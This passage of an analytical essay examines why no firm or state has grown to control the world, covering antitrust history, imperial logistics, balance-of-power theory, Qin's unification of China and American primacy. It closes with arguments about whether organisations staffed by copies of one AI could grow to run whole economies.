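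Many of these companies later lost market share without a court order to break them up. U.S. Steel's share of American steel production fell from about two-thirds in 1901 to about half in 1911. The company kept prices high, which helped competitors grow, and in 1920 the Supreme Court declined to break it up. Its decline doesn't show what the market would have done alone, because the threat of prosecution may have discouraged the company from buying the competitors that were taking its customers.

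Antitrust law therefore seems to account for much of the competition within some industries, especially where firms could profit by merging with their closest rivals. It is less useful for explaining why one firm doesn't run every industry. In the 1960s, American regulators resisted mergers between competitors but allowed many between unrelated businesses, and companies such as ITT bought businesses as different as hotels and bakeries. Investors came to value many of these conglomerates at less than their parts would be worth separately, and owners broke up many of them in the following decades. The costs of managing unrelated businesses probably mattered more in these cases than legal limits on size.

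Governments can also impose a single organisation on an economy. Soviet planners directed most production for about six decades, while the law banned most private competitors. Becker and Murphy note that firms in centrally planned economies were large and made far more of their own supplies than firms in market economies did. Central planning evidently worked well enough to last, but it didn't have to outcompete independent firms at home to survive.

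Even governments that otherwise leave firms alone usually stop them from taking each other's property by force. The East India Company often operated without this restraint. By 1803, it had an army of about 200,000 men and was taxing and governing much of India. It lost its power to the British state rather than to a commercial rival. Parliament ended its trading monopolies in stages, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

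## Why has no state ever ruled the whole world?

Governments usually stop firms from seizing each other's property, but no higher authority stops governments from seizing each other's land. States have conquered their neighbours for 5,000 years, yet even the British Empire, the largest state in history, held only about a quarter of the world's land at its peak around 1920. Rivals have often joined forces against a leading state, but other limits would have restrained it even without these alliances.

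### Power falls with distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described the loss-of-strength gradient. A state is strongest at home, and the force it can apply elsewhere falls with distance. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains his simplest case, a world with two countries on a straight line.

Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B has 60. Their capitals are 1,000 kilometres apart, and an army loses 5 units of strength for every 100 kilometres it travels. A's army would reach B's capital with a strength of 50, too little to defeat B. The two are equally strong 900 kilometres from A's capital, so B survives with a small territory. If better roads cut the loss to 3 units per 100 kilometres, A's army would arrive with 70 and win. A can conquer B only if its advantage in home strength exceeds the strength its army loses on the way.

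Armies lose strength on longer campaigns partly because they must carry food. The Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated in the eleventh century that a soldier needed one porter to march for 18 days and three porters to march for 31. An expedition of 100,000 men could therefore include 50,000 soldiers on the shorter campaign but only 25,000 on the longer one.

This does not set a fixed maximum size, because an empire can feed new armies from the land it conquers and base them near the next enemy. But it then has to trust the commanders of those armies.

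### Generals and governors who become rivals

Orders lose accuracy as they pass through the layers of a state, as they do in a firm. A governor with an army can also stop obeying altogether. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that empires with several equally strong armies under different commanders either behaved like separate states or broke up into separate states.

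In the eighth century, the Chinese emperor Xuanzong gave his frontier governors more power so they could respond faster to attacks. The strongest of them, An Lushan, revolted in 755, partly because people already suspected him of planning to. In 1399, similar suspicion led to war between a later emperor in the south and his uncle, who coordinated defence in the north. The uncle won and moved the capital from Nanjing to Beijing to control the northern army himself.

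Roman emperors faced the same problem. Commanders of the largest armies rebelled in AD 69 and 193. From the 260s, emperors relied more on armies that travelled with them, but an emperor could fight on only one front at a time. Diocletian therefore divided the empire among four rulers with separate capitals. After he retired, the arrangement collapsed into civil wars.

### The best size for a state

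Even with loyal generals, a larger state has more people who dislike its policies. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs this disadvantage against the savings from spreading the cost of public goods, such as courts and defence, among more taxpayers.

In a simple version of their model, people live along a line, and those further from the capital like its policies less. The average cost per person is

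c = k/s + a·s/4

Here s is the state's population, k is the fixed cost of government, and a measures how much people lose by living under policies that don't suit them. The average person lives a quarter of the state's length from the capital, so the second term is divided by 4. The cost is lowest when s = 2√(k/a). If government costs $16 billion a year and a is $40 per million people, the best population is 40 million. Each person then pays $400 in tax and loses an average of $400 from unsuitable policies.

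People at the edges of a state live twice as far from the capital as the average person, so they would prefer a state of about 28 million people. This helps explain why Alesina and Spolaore expect democracy to lead to secession and to more states than would be best overall.

Threats of war favour larger states. If every state must spend another $48 billion a year on defence, the best population in the example doubles to 80 million. Trade barriers also favour larger states, because their people have a larger home market. Free trade gives people in small states access to foreign markets, so the model predicts more states as economies become more integrated. Between 1950 and 2000, trade grew, democracy spread, and the membership of the United Nations more than tripled from 60. This fits the model, though the collapse of the colonial empires and the Soviet Union had other causes too.

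Voters did not choose the borders of most empires. *Economics of the size of nations* (The Tufts Daily, 2005) points out that rulers who care little about their subjects' preferences may build inefficiently large states. These rulers still must pay soldiers to suppress revolts, so a province can cost more to hold than it yields in taxes.

A world state would also have no foreign enemies, so its provinces would no longer need it for protection. In the example, the best population would fall from 80 million back to 40 million as soon as the state defeated its last rival.

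### How far empires have reached

Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, measured the areas of more than 100 states, mostly from historical atlases.

| Period | Area of the largest state at the time (million km²) | Share of the world's land, excluding Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| 2850–700 BC | 0.15–1.3 | 0.1–1% |
| 500 BC–AD 1600 | 2.3–24 | 2–18% |
| 1925 | 34 | 26% |
| 1975 | 22.5 | 17% |

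In the first period, a rider without fresh horses could carry a message at most 100 kilometres a day. A circular empire of 1.3 million square kilometres would have a radius of about 650 kilometres, so central control weakened at roughly the distance a message travelled in a week. The Persian Empire then grew to more than 5 million square kilometres. Taagepera attributes this partly to relay stations, which sped up messages, and partly to better ways of delegating power to governors while keeping the ability to take it back.

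European empires grew after 1600 even though messages did not travel much faster until the telegraph. They grew because European technology was improving so quickly that Europeans could conquer other peoples before the technology spread to them. When the conquered peoples caught up, most of these empires broke apart.

The areas are only rough guides to power. Taagepera credits the Mongol Empire with 24 million square kilometres around 1300, although its main parts were largely independent by then. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects that the data rest on old research and omit some empires. Peter Turchin and colleagues later added eight empires to the list. Such omissions probably affect averages across many empires more than the size of the largest one.

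Empires have grown larger without lasting longer. According to *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in a 2024 book, the largest have typically stayed at or above half their maximum size for about 180 years, with no upward trend over five millennia. Faster communication evidently helped rulers expand more than it helped them prevent collapse.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How Top States Have Become Larger*, calculate that one state would cover the world around the year 4400 if the largest state's area kept growing on its 5,000-year trend. Extending the trend in the most populous state's share of world population gives a date of about 5300. They stress that neither date is a prediction. Taagepera's 1978 paper fitted a curve that flattens as it approaches the total land area, and on that curve even the three largest states together would hold only 75 per cent of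 the land by the year 3000. The area of the world's largest state has also fallen since 1925, and Russia, the largest today, covers about 17 million square kilometres.

### Why China united and Europe did not

China and Western Europe cover similar areas, at about 2.8 and 2.5 million square kilometres. A single government ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years up to 1800, but after Rome fell, no state united a large part of Europe for more than a few decades. Ko and colleagues count 37 European states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300.

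Jared Diamond, a geographer, attributed the difference to Europe's "fractured land", with its mountain barriers, peninsulas and large islands. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested this idea by simulating the period from 1000 BC to AD 1500. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each hexagon starts as an independent state, and fertile ones fight more often. When states i and j fight over a hexagon, the chance that i takes it is

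Yᵢ/(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1/(1 + h)

Y is the total farm productivity of a state's land, and h measures how much rough terrain or extreme temperatures hinder conquest. A state nine times as productive as its enemy wins 90 per cent of wars on easy ground, where h = 0. If h = 2, it wins 30 per cent, and two-thirds of wars change nothing. Conquest is rarer across the sea than on land. Hexagons on a border can secede, especially where the terrain is difficult or the state has a long frontier.

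They ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's land and adding up the results. A region ruled by a single state scores 1, and one split equally among five states scores 0.2. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 simulated years and approached 1 by the end, when Europe was still at about 0.2. They then changed the geography to find out what caused the gap.

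| Change to the simulation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Equal productivity everywhere | Almost the same |
| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | Europe unites a few centuries after China |
| Both changes | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

Either obstacles or the location of good farmland can therefore produce the difference on its own. Northern China has one large, fertile plain, and whoever united it could overpower the other regions. Europe's good land is more scattered. Removing the obstacles also removes secession from the model, so little stops a large state from growing in the last two versions.

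The historian Philip Hoffman objects that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33 per cent of China's traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 per cent of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that where the high land lies matters more than how much there is. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Europe's centres of population, while China's highest land lies mostly to the south and west of its central plain. Turchin argues that China's early and repeated unification is what needs explaining, since division is common elsewhere. The political scientist Victoria Hui considers both China's unification and Europe's division much less inevitable than geographical accounts imply. The simulation allows for luck in individual wars, but not for differences in leadership or strategy.

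The simulation still produced the basic contrast after many changes to its data and its rules for war, but the explanation for the contrast is less certain. *Fractured-Land and the Puzzle of Political Unification* (Koyama 2019) described topography as necessary but not sufficient for the contrast, while the published paper found it sufficient but not necessary. The simulation also produced nothing like the Mongol Empire, and it put large states in parts of Africa and the Americas that had none. The researchers improved the fit by adjusting for disease and the slow spread of maize, but they did so after seeing the errors.

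### Enemies on one side or on several

Ko and colleagues attribute the contrast between China and Europe to where attacks came from. China's main threat came from horse-riding nomads on the grasslands to its north, while Europe faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Muslim powers from the south.

Suppose each threatened frontier needs an army of strength 50. An army loses 50 units of strength between the middle of the continent and either edge, and its cost is the square of its strength. If threats come from both sides, an empire with one central army needs a strength of 100, which costs 10,000. Two states with an army on each frontier would spend 2,500 each, or 5,000 in total. If the threat comes from one side, an empire can put a single army of strength 50 there and spread the cost over the whole continent. A small frontier state would have to pay for the same army alone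 while also competing with its neighbour. The empire could defend two frontiers more cheaply with two armies, but it would risk a revolt like An Lushan's.

To test the model, Ko and colleagues used records of nomad attacks on China from 220 BC to 1839, which averaged 2.5 per decade. Each additional attack in a decade was associated with a slightly lower chance of unity in that decade, but with an estimated long-run chance 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points higher. This is reasonable evidence that the attacks contributed to China's unity, though bad weather could have affected both the attacks and Chinese politics. The researchers adjusted for recorded droughts and floods. They lacked the data to run the same test on Europe, and their model can't explain why Europe's states kept multiplying after 1100, when outside threats had eased. For that period they point to independent cities and the power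 of the Catholic Church.

### Why Rome had no successor

Rome shows that Europe's geography did not rule out a large empire. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome's success depended on conditions that did not return. Rome lay at the edge of the older state system of the eastern Mediterranean, drew on an unusually large share of Italy's men for its armies, and gained control of the sea before strong competitors developed in the west.

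After the western Roman Empire fell, the kingdoms that replaced it gradually lost the ability to collect taxes. Kings paid warriors with land instead, which gave nobles resources of their own. The Church and later the towns also became powerful. Charlemagne could conquer much of Western Europe, but his successors had little revenue to hold it together. In northern China, by contrast, conquerors restored the registers used for taxation and conscription, so a new dynasty could again raise large armies.

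Simulations by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fit this account. In runs that began with the political map of AD 250 and added random crises, the Roman Empire never recovered after it collapsed, while China reunited after every collapse. In reality, Charles V came closest to reuniting Europe in the sixteenth century, but he had inherited most of his lands, governed them separately and divided them between his son and his brother.

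### Which limits technology has weakened

Distance is the limit that technology has weakened most. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a message between continents from months to hours. Taagepera noted that by 1978 even small states could strike anywhere in the world in less time than a pharaoh needed to send a message to his border guards. Aircraft have also made seas and mountains easier to cross. But being able to destroy a distant city with a missile does not enable a state to govern it, and troops who occupy a country still need supplies and nearby bases.

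Rulers can now supervise distant governors more closely, so a governor is less likely to drift into independence unnoticed. But rulers still depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or seize power.

Technology has done less to overcome the diversity of populations. The British Empire broke up even though messages and troops could travel faster than ever, because many of its subjects wanted to govern themselves and Britain could no longer afford to stop them.

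## Do weaker states join forces against the strongest?

Distance, disloyal governors and unwilling subjects can stop an empire from growing even if its rivals never cooperate. According to balance-of-power theory, rivals also respond to a growing state by building up their armies or allying against it, which scholars call balancing. If they do this reliably, a state that pulls ahead meets more resistance, much as a bacterium that becomes common supports more of the viruses that kill it.

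### From a maxim to a mechanism

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), found balancing throughout ancient Greek politics. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra in 371 BC, then changed sides. The Athenians claimed to act from generosity, but Hume thought they feared the winner. He acknowledged that no general alliance formed against Rome as it spread around the Mediterranean. Several kings even helped Rome defeat the states that might have protected them. Only Hiero of Syracuse seemed to understand the danger. Although he was an ally of Rome, he sent aid to Carthage because nobody could restrain Rome if Carthage fell. Hume regarded balancing as common sense but thought rulers of his own time still often ignored it.

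Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a balance of power can form without wise rulers. No authority above states protects them, so each has to look after its own survival, either by strengthening itself or by finding allies. Waltz compared the result to a market, where firms that want only profit drive prices down without meaning to. Similarly, a king who would like to rule the world still resists a neighbour who might do it first. If every king does this, none rules the world, and a balance results even though none of them wanted one.

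However, *Waltz theory of international politics*, a reader's summary of Waltz's book, reports that he concedes the theory predicts only a rough balance, which makes it hard to tell when the prediction has failed.

### Which states a balance protects

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) turned the idea into a mathematical model. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose later extended it to include economic growth, the costs of war and geography. In the basic version, each state holds a share of one resource, which also measures its military strength. A coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone else. States want more of the resource, but they put survival first. Only essential states are sure to survive, meaning those that can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

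Suppose states A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 per cent. Any two of A, B and C have a majority, so all three are essential. D is not essential, because it can reach at most 45 per cent with one partner, and any two of the others can win without it.

Suppose A and B threaten to divide C between them. B can't let A gain more than 10, because A would then hold over half and could conquer B next. C can therefore offer A those 10 in return for peace, and A can accept because it would gain no more from a war. The shares become 50, 30, 15 and 5. A and an alliance of the other three can't defeat each other, and none of the three will help A, since any further gain would let it conquer them all. C has lost two-fifths of its resources but remains independent.

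D can't save itself in this way. If it gave A everything it had, A would hold only 45 per cent and would still be vulnerable to B and C. The three larger states can divide D between them and end up with, say, 42, 31 and 27 per cent. Any two of them still hold a majority, so all three remain safe.

The model assumes that everyone can measure strength exactly and that the stronger side always wins. Real states often misjudge both strength and who would win, so they may not notice in time that a rival is approaching half of the total strength.

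### The partitions of Poland

Eighteenth-century Poland was large, but it had a small army, and a single member of its parliament could block legislation. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria threatened to intervene to limit Russia's gains. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that all three powers take land from Poland instead. In 1772 they took nearly a third of its territory.

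Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, call this kind of bargain compensation, which lets great powers grow without changing their relative positions. The bargain preserved peace among the three powers but harmed a state that none of them needed as an ally.

Poland then tried to become stronger. It allied with Prussia in 1790 and abolished the parliamentary veto in 1791. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia abandoned its ally and joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest in 1795, and Poland did not regain full independence until 1918. All three powers that divided it were still great powers in 1914.

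### Why balancing fails

Even states that would benefit from an alliance may leave others to form it. Suppose an expanding state has three neighbours, any two of which could stop it. Each neighbour values safety at 10 and would lose 6 by fighting. A neighbour therefore gains 4 if it joins one other in the fight, but 10 if it lets the other two fight. If each waits for the others, nobody stops the expanding state. Leaving the fighting to others, known as free-riding, especially tempts distant states, which can expect the expanding state's immediate neighbours to fight first.

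States may also be unsure whom to balance against, because several states may be expanding at once, and an alliance that defeats one may clear the way for another.

Some states add to the stronger side's lead by joining it instead of balancing against it. Scholars call this bandwagoning. A weak state may do so to avoid destruction, but *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) emphasised states that hope to share the spoils. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had almost defeated it.

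Finally, balancing may come too late if conquests make the conqueror stronger. In the model, suppose a state with 40 per cent of the total conquers a neighbour with 6 per cent and then another with 5. It now holds 51 per cent, and no coalition can stop it. How quickly a real state reaches that point depends on whether it can tax and recruit the people it conquers.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

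All four problems helped the state of Qin unite China in 221 BC. By then, the states of ancient China had resisted domination for more than three centuries. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) names five states that sought to dominate the others before Qin did. Each was defeated by its rivals or its own overexpansion.

Qin was among the weaker great powers until 356 BC, when it began to reform its government. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, gave land to registered men and taxed them heavily, and conscripted soldiers from the whole population. Other states had tried most of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

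| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving great powers | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started in the second period. Its targets formed only eight alliances in response. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three won but did not stop its rise. Its six main rivals kept fighting each other, in 27 of the period's 95 wars.

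For decades Qin didn't look like the main threat, because the state of Qi was stronger. In 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi, the rival best able to resist Qin. Qin became the obvious danger only after that, when most of the other states had already lost too much to recover.

Qin also worked to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it promised the state of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu agreed but received only 6 li. It attacked Qin in anger and lost. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general defeated Qin, so Qin bribed officials in the general's home state to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

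Qin seized nearby land first and used it as a base for campaigns further away. By 257 BC it held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the six other states together could no longer match its strength. The alliance of 247 BC still defeated Qin, so holding half the territory did not settle the outcome as neatly as in the model. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered all six states, one at a time.

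Hui compares this with Europe between 1495 and 1815. The French kings and the Habsburgs, Europe's most ambitious rulers for much of that time, hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. They could win wars but struggled to pay for them or to hold what they conquered. Revolutionary France introduced conscription and better taxation, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating the continent. This suggests that Europe stayed divided partly because its would-be conquerors were badly organised, not only because their rivals joined forces against them effectively. But geography also differed between the two cases, so the comparison can't separate its effects from those of organisation.

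### What happens across many systems

To find out whether Qin's victory was unusual, Kaufman and colleagues assembled eight case studies from outside modern Europe. They left out modern Europe because scholars had developed the theory to explain it. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, Greece and Persia, Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In each case, the researchers asked whether power stayed divided among several strong states, and whether states responded to a potential hegemon by allying, arming or copying its methods.

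In these cases, hegemony was the recurring outcome. This is strong evidence against the claim that balancing almost always prevents domination, but weaker evidence that one state could rule everyone, because Kaufman and colleagues count a state as dominant if it controls most of a system. Rome meets that definition, although it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. Weaker states can also survive under hegemony. Korea and Vietnam accepted Ming China's superior rank but kept their own governments.

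Outsiders can also restore a balance. As a conqueror expands, it reaches peoples who were previously too distant to matter, and they may organise to resist. Russia and the United States entered European politics from its edges in this way and helped defeat states that threatened to dominate its centre. This cannot happen in a system that already covers the whole world, because it has no outsiders.

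The theory has more support in Europe itself, but mainly on land. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over the five centuries since 1495. They found that European states often allied against the continent's leading power but seldom against the leading sea power. More states allied with the leading sea power than against it, and opposing alliances were fewer and smaller when power at sea was more concentrated.

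Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers seem less dangerous because they want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Another possible reason is that states needed a sea power's help against a threat on land. Britain, for example, paid Austria and Prussia to fight Napoleon. Some alliances with the leading sea power were therefore attempts to balance against another state.

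### Did European states really balance?

In 1994 the historian Paul Schroeder disputed the theory even for Europe, arguing that states between 1648 and 1945 had often responded to threats in other ways. Many declared neutrality or stayed out of disputes. Others sided with the stronger power, or tried to remove the cause of the conflict through agreements that bound all sides. During the Napoleonic Wars, Austria, Prussia and Russia each allied with France at some point.

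Some realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, accepted that his evidence contradicted one of Waltz's predictions but criticised his concepts. For example, it can be hard to tell whether a state has submitted to a stronger one or is only delaying resistance. Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, but the following year both joined the coalition that defeated him. Hui adds that balancing was at least stronger in Europe than in ancient China, because Britain was determined to resist France, even if for selfish reasons.

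These replies support only a modest version of the theory. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), suggests that a weak version may be salvageable. His summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, explains that this version would separate the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about how power ends up distributed. A growing state would give others a reason to resist, but they may not resist, or may resist and lose. Schroeder's cases and Qin's conquests both fit this version, but it doesn't guarantee that many states will survive.

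### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some people thought it should use this lead to impose a new world order. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

The monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States limited power. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They concluded that the attack alone would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. To rule the Soviet Union, the United States would also have had to invade and occupy it, but it had cut its own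 armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

The effect of restraint is harder to measure, because leaders seldom have to rely on it when an attack also looks unlikely to succeed. In 1946 the American government proposed to give up its bombs once an international agency controlled all atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. In 1950 NSC-68, a secret policy review, advised against a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs can't be the whole explanation. But by then a war could also have brought nuclear attacks on America's allies.

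The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly mainly by building its own bomb. Spies supplied much of the design, and the first test came in 1949, when American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date. Without the spies, the Soviet project would probably have taken another year or two. The Americans therefore had little time to turn their lead into control, less than they had expected.

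Most of Western Europe, meanwhile, allied with the stronger side. In 1949 ten European countries joined the United States and Canada in NATO, because the Soviet army was much closer and seemed more likely to attack. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats, which depend on distance and apparent intentions as well as power. His theory fits NATO well, but it weakens the case that balancing prevents world domination, because a state that seems harmless could grow too strong to resist before the others allied against it.

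### American primacy after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable power. Balance-of-power theory seemed to predict an alliance against it. Waltz expected a balance to return, and in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) he defended his approach against critics who thought it obsolete. No great alliance formed in the decades that followed.

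Some scholars argued that states were resisting in milder ways, which they called soft balancing. France, Germany and Russia, for example, opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. But Kaufman and colleagues cite the objection that this is ordinary diplomatic friction. Their opposition did not stop the invasion and did little to offset American military power.

Levy and Thompson find the lack of an alliance against the United States unsurprising, since states have seldom united against the leading sea power. The United States was also far from the other great powers and had not tried to annex them. Russia and China had nuclear weapons, so they could deter an invasion without allies. Free-riding probably mattered too, because a rival that acted alone against the United States would have carried most of the burden while others shared the benefit.

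The United States didn't control the world even when no alliance opposed it. American and allied troops took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, but the United States then spent more than eight years fighting insurgents and trying to build a government. If one medium-sized country was that hard to control, governing many would have been impractical. The United States also largely chose to work through allies and trade, which gave other states less reason to combine against it. Neither period therefore shows what a government set on ruling the world could have done with the same lead.

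Trade also helped other states catch up. China's share of world output, measured at market exchange rates, rose from less than 2 per cent in 1991 to about 17 per cent in 2023. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, according to its publisher's summary, describes a trade-off in which the United States has to accommodate the economic growth of competitors such as China if it wants to stay militarily dominant. Trying to suppress that growth might lead a competitor to conclude that it had to arm against the United States, but allowing it gives the competitor the means to do so.

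Analysts disagree about how far the American lead has shrunk. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) argues that the world is still closer to unipolar than to bipolar or multipolar, citing American military strength, technology firms and alliances. A response from the Cato Institute accepts that the United States is the most powerful state but argues that unipolarity is over. Even if it is over, China gained most of its ground through economic growth and borrowed technology, with little help from allies.

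## Would AI remove the limits on how large an organisation can grow?

Firms and empires have had to work through people, who misunderstand orders, keep knowledge to themselves and pursue their own interests. An organisation staffed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, might avoid much of this. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that such an organisation could grow far larger than any present company and perhaps take in a whole national economy.

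### Many workers with one aim

Dai starts with the large advantages that size already has. A big firm can spread fixed costs over more sales and may benefit from network effects. Monopolies in related industries can also gain by merging. Suppose one firm has a monopoly on car batteries and another on electric cars, and each car needs one battery. Buyers want 100 − P cars at a price of P thousand dollars. If we ignore production costs, the battery maker earns most by charging $50,000 per battery. The carmaker then charges $75,000 per car and sells 25, and the two firms together earn about $1.9 million. If they merged, the car division could get its batteries at cost. The merged firm would charge $50,000 per car, sell 50 and earn $2.5 million, so its owners and customers would both gain.

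Dai thought firms stop growing because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. Many of these costs arise because people want different things. They include principal-agent problems, and deals that two departments miss because neither trusts the other's figures. If every worker were a copy of one AI that reliably tried to do what the chief executive wanted, these problems would largely disappear. Dai saw no efficiency reason against letting copies of a single AI control everything. He thought some countries might realise this, nationalise their productive resources, put them under one AGI, and so outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

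Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had made a related argument about software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He called a group of such copies a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Members that accept deletion could be much more productive. The group could save a worker's state at its most alert, run a copy on a short task, delete it, and start the next task from the same saved state. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best copies. Shulman expected copies to multiply until their wages barely paid for the computers they ran on. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other workers for hardware.

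Deletion would also help with a weakness in Dai's argument, which is that copies may stop sharing aims once they have different experiences. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of acquiring an aim of its own. After 1,000 days, about 63 per cent would have done so. If the organisation replaced every copy with the saved original each night, the proportion would stay at about 0.1 per cent. Animals get a similar benefit from growing each new body from a single cell. But the organisation would lose whatever the deleted copies had learned, unless it could keep their knowledge without their new aims.

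### Why successful firms don't multiply

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why today's companies aren't all descendants of one exceptionally efficient firm. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and some go bankrupt, but they can't replicate themselves. A company that opens a new division has to staff it with different people, and the division may lack whatever made the parent successful. By contrast, a bacterium with a useful mutation passes it on to nearly all its descendants.

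If AI systems did all the work, a firm could copy its staff exactly. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google run this way. Copies of an AI chief executive replace its 30,000 middle managers, review all its code and answer its customers. A central AI absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new, specialised ones. Patel expects almost no miscommunication between them. In Williamson's model of management layers, even a small reduction in miscommunication makes a vastly larger firm profitable.

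Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his sketch roughly describes how such firms would work. He also doubts that one firm would inevitably take over the economy, for a reason he takes from Branwen. A company can plan quickly and in detail but still be wrong, and profits and losses provide a slower check that doesn't depend on the company's own beliefs. Bankruptcy stops a company from making more bad decisions, even though it doesn't reveal which of the company's billions of decisions were bad.

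A firm that bought all its suppliers and rivals would lose this check. Copies of its AI might all agree that a plan was working because they relied on the same mistaken forecast. The firm could make its departments compete for computing power, but it would still have to decide how to score them.

### When headquarters should own everything

A large firm also has to deal with local managers knowing things that headquarters doesn't. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. Each of the three can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. How hard they try depends on how much of the resulting profit they expect to keep. That share depends on what each could earn without the others, which in turn depends on who owns the cafés.

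The model divides the profit by imagining that the three join the business in random order and that each receives what they add on joining. The managers can't work together without headquarters. A manager therefore joins last a third of the time, joins headquarters before the other manager does a sixth of the time, and comes before headquarters half the time. The incentive from joining last is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest of a manager's incentive is

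central ownership: λv/6

local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

Here v is the value of a little extra effort when the manager and headquarters have only that manager's café. The coordination multiplier, λ, multiplies this value when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of v that the manager could produce alone. Under central ownership, a manager without headquarters has no café and produces nothing, so α does not appear.

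Central ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, so directing the cafés together must make effort more than 60 per cent more valuable. Central ownership can be better overall even when λ is somewhat below 1.6, because it also gives headquarters a stronger incentive.

Local knowledge can reverse the result. Suppose each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has, the kind Hayek thought planners could never collect. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the other café when it works with only one manager. The incentive under central ownership falls to v/6, and local ownership is better whenever α is above zero, however large λ is.

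Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can turn much of this knowledge into something headquarters can own. Models can read old records, learn skilled workers' methods from transcripts, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. Once the knowledge is transferable, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. If there are N similar cafés and it can handle only K of them, central ownership is better if

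λ > (N/K)·(1 + α·(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle them all. AI makes central ownership more attractive by raising K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

This is a better argument for combining related businesses than for combining all businesses. Directing a bakery and a shipyard together adds little, so λ is close to 1, and one headquarters has little reason to own both unless their managers could achieve almost nothing alone. However, the model assumes that managers need a reward to make an effort. If AI copies ran the businesses and worked equally hard for any owner, local ownership would lose the advantage it has in the model.

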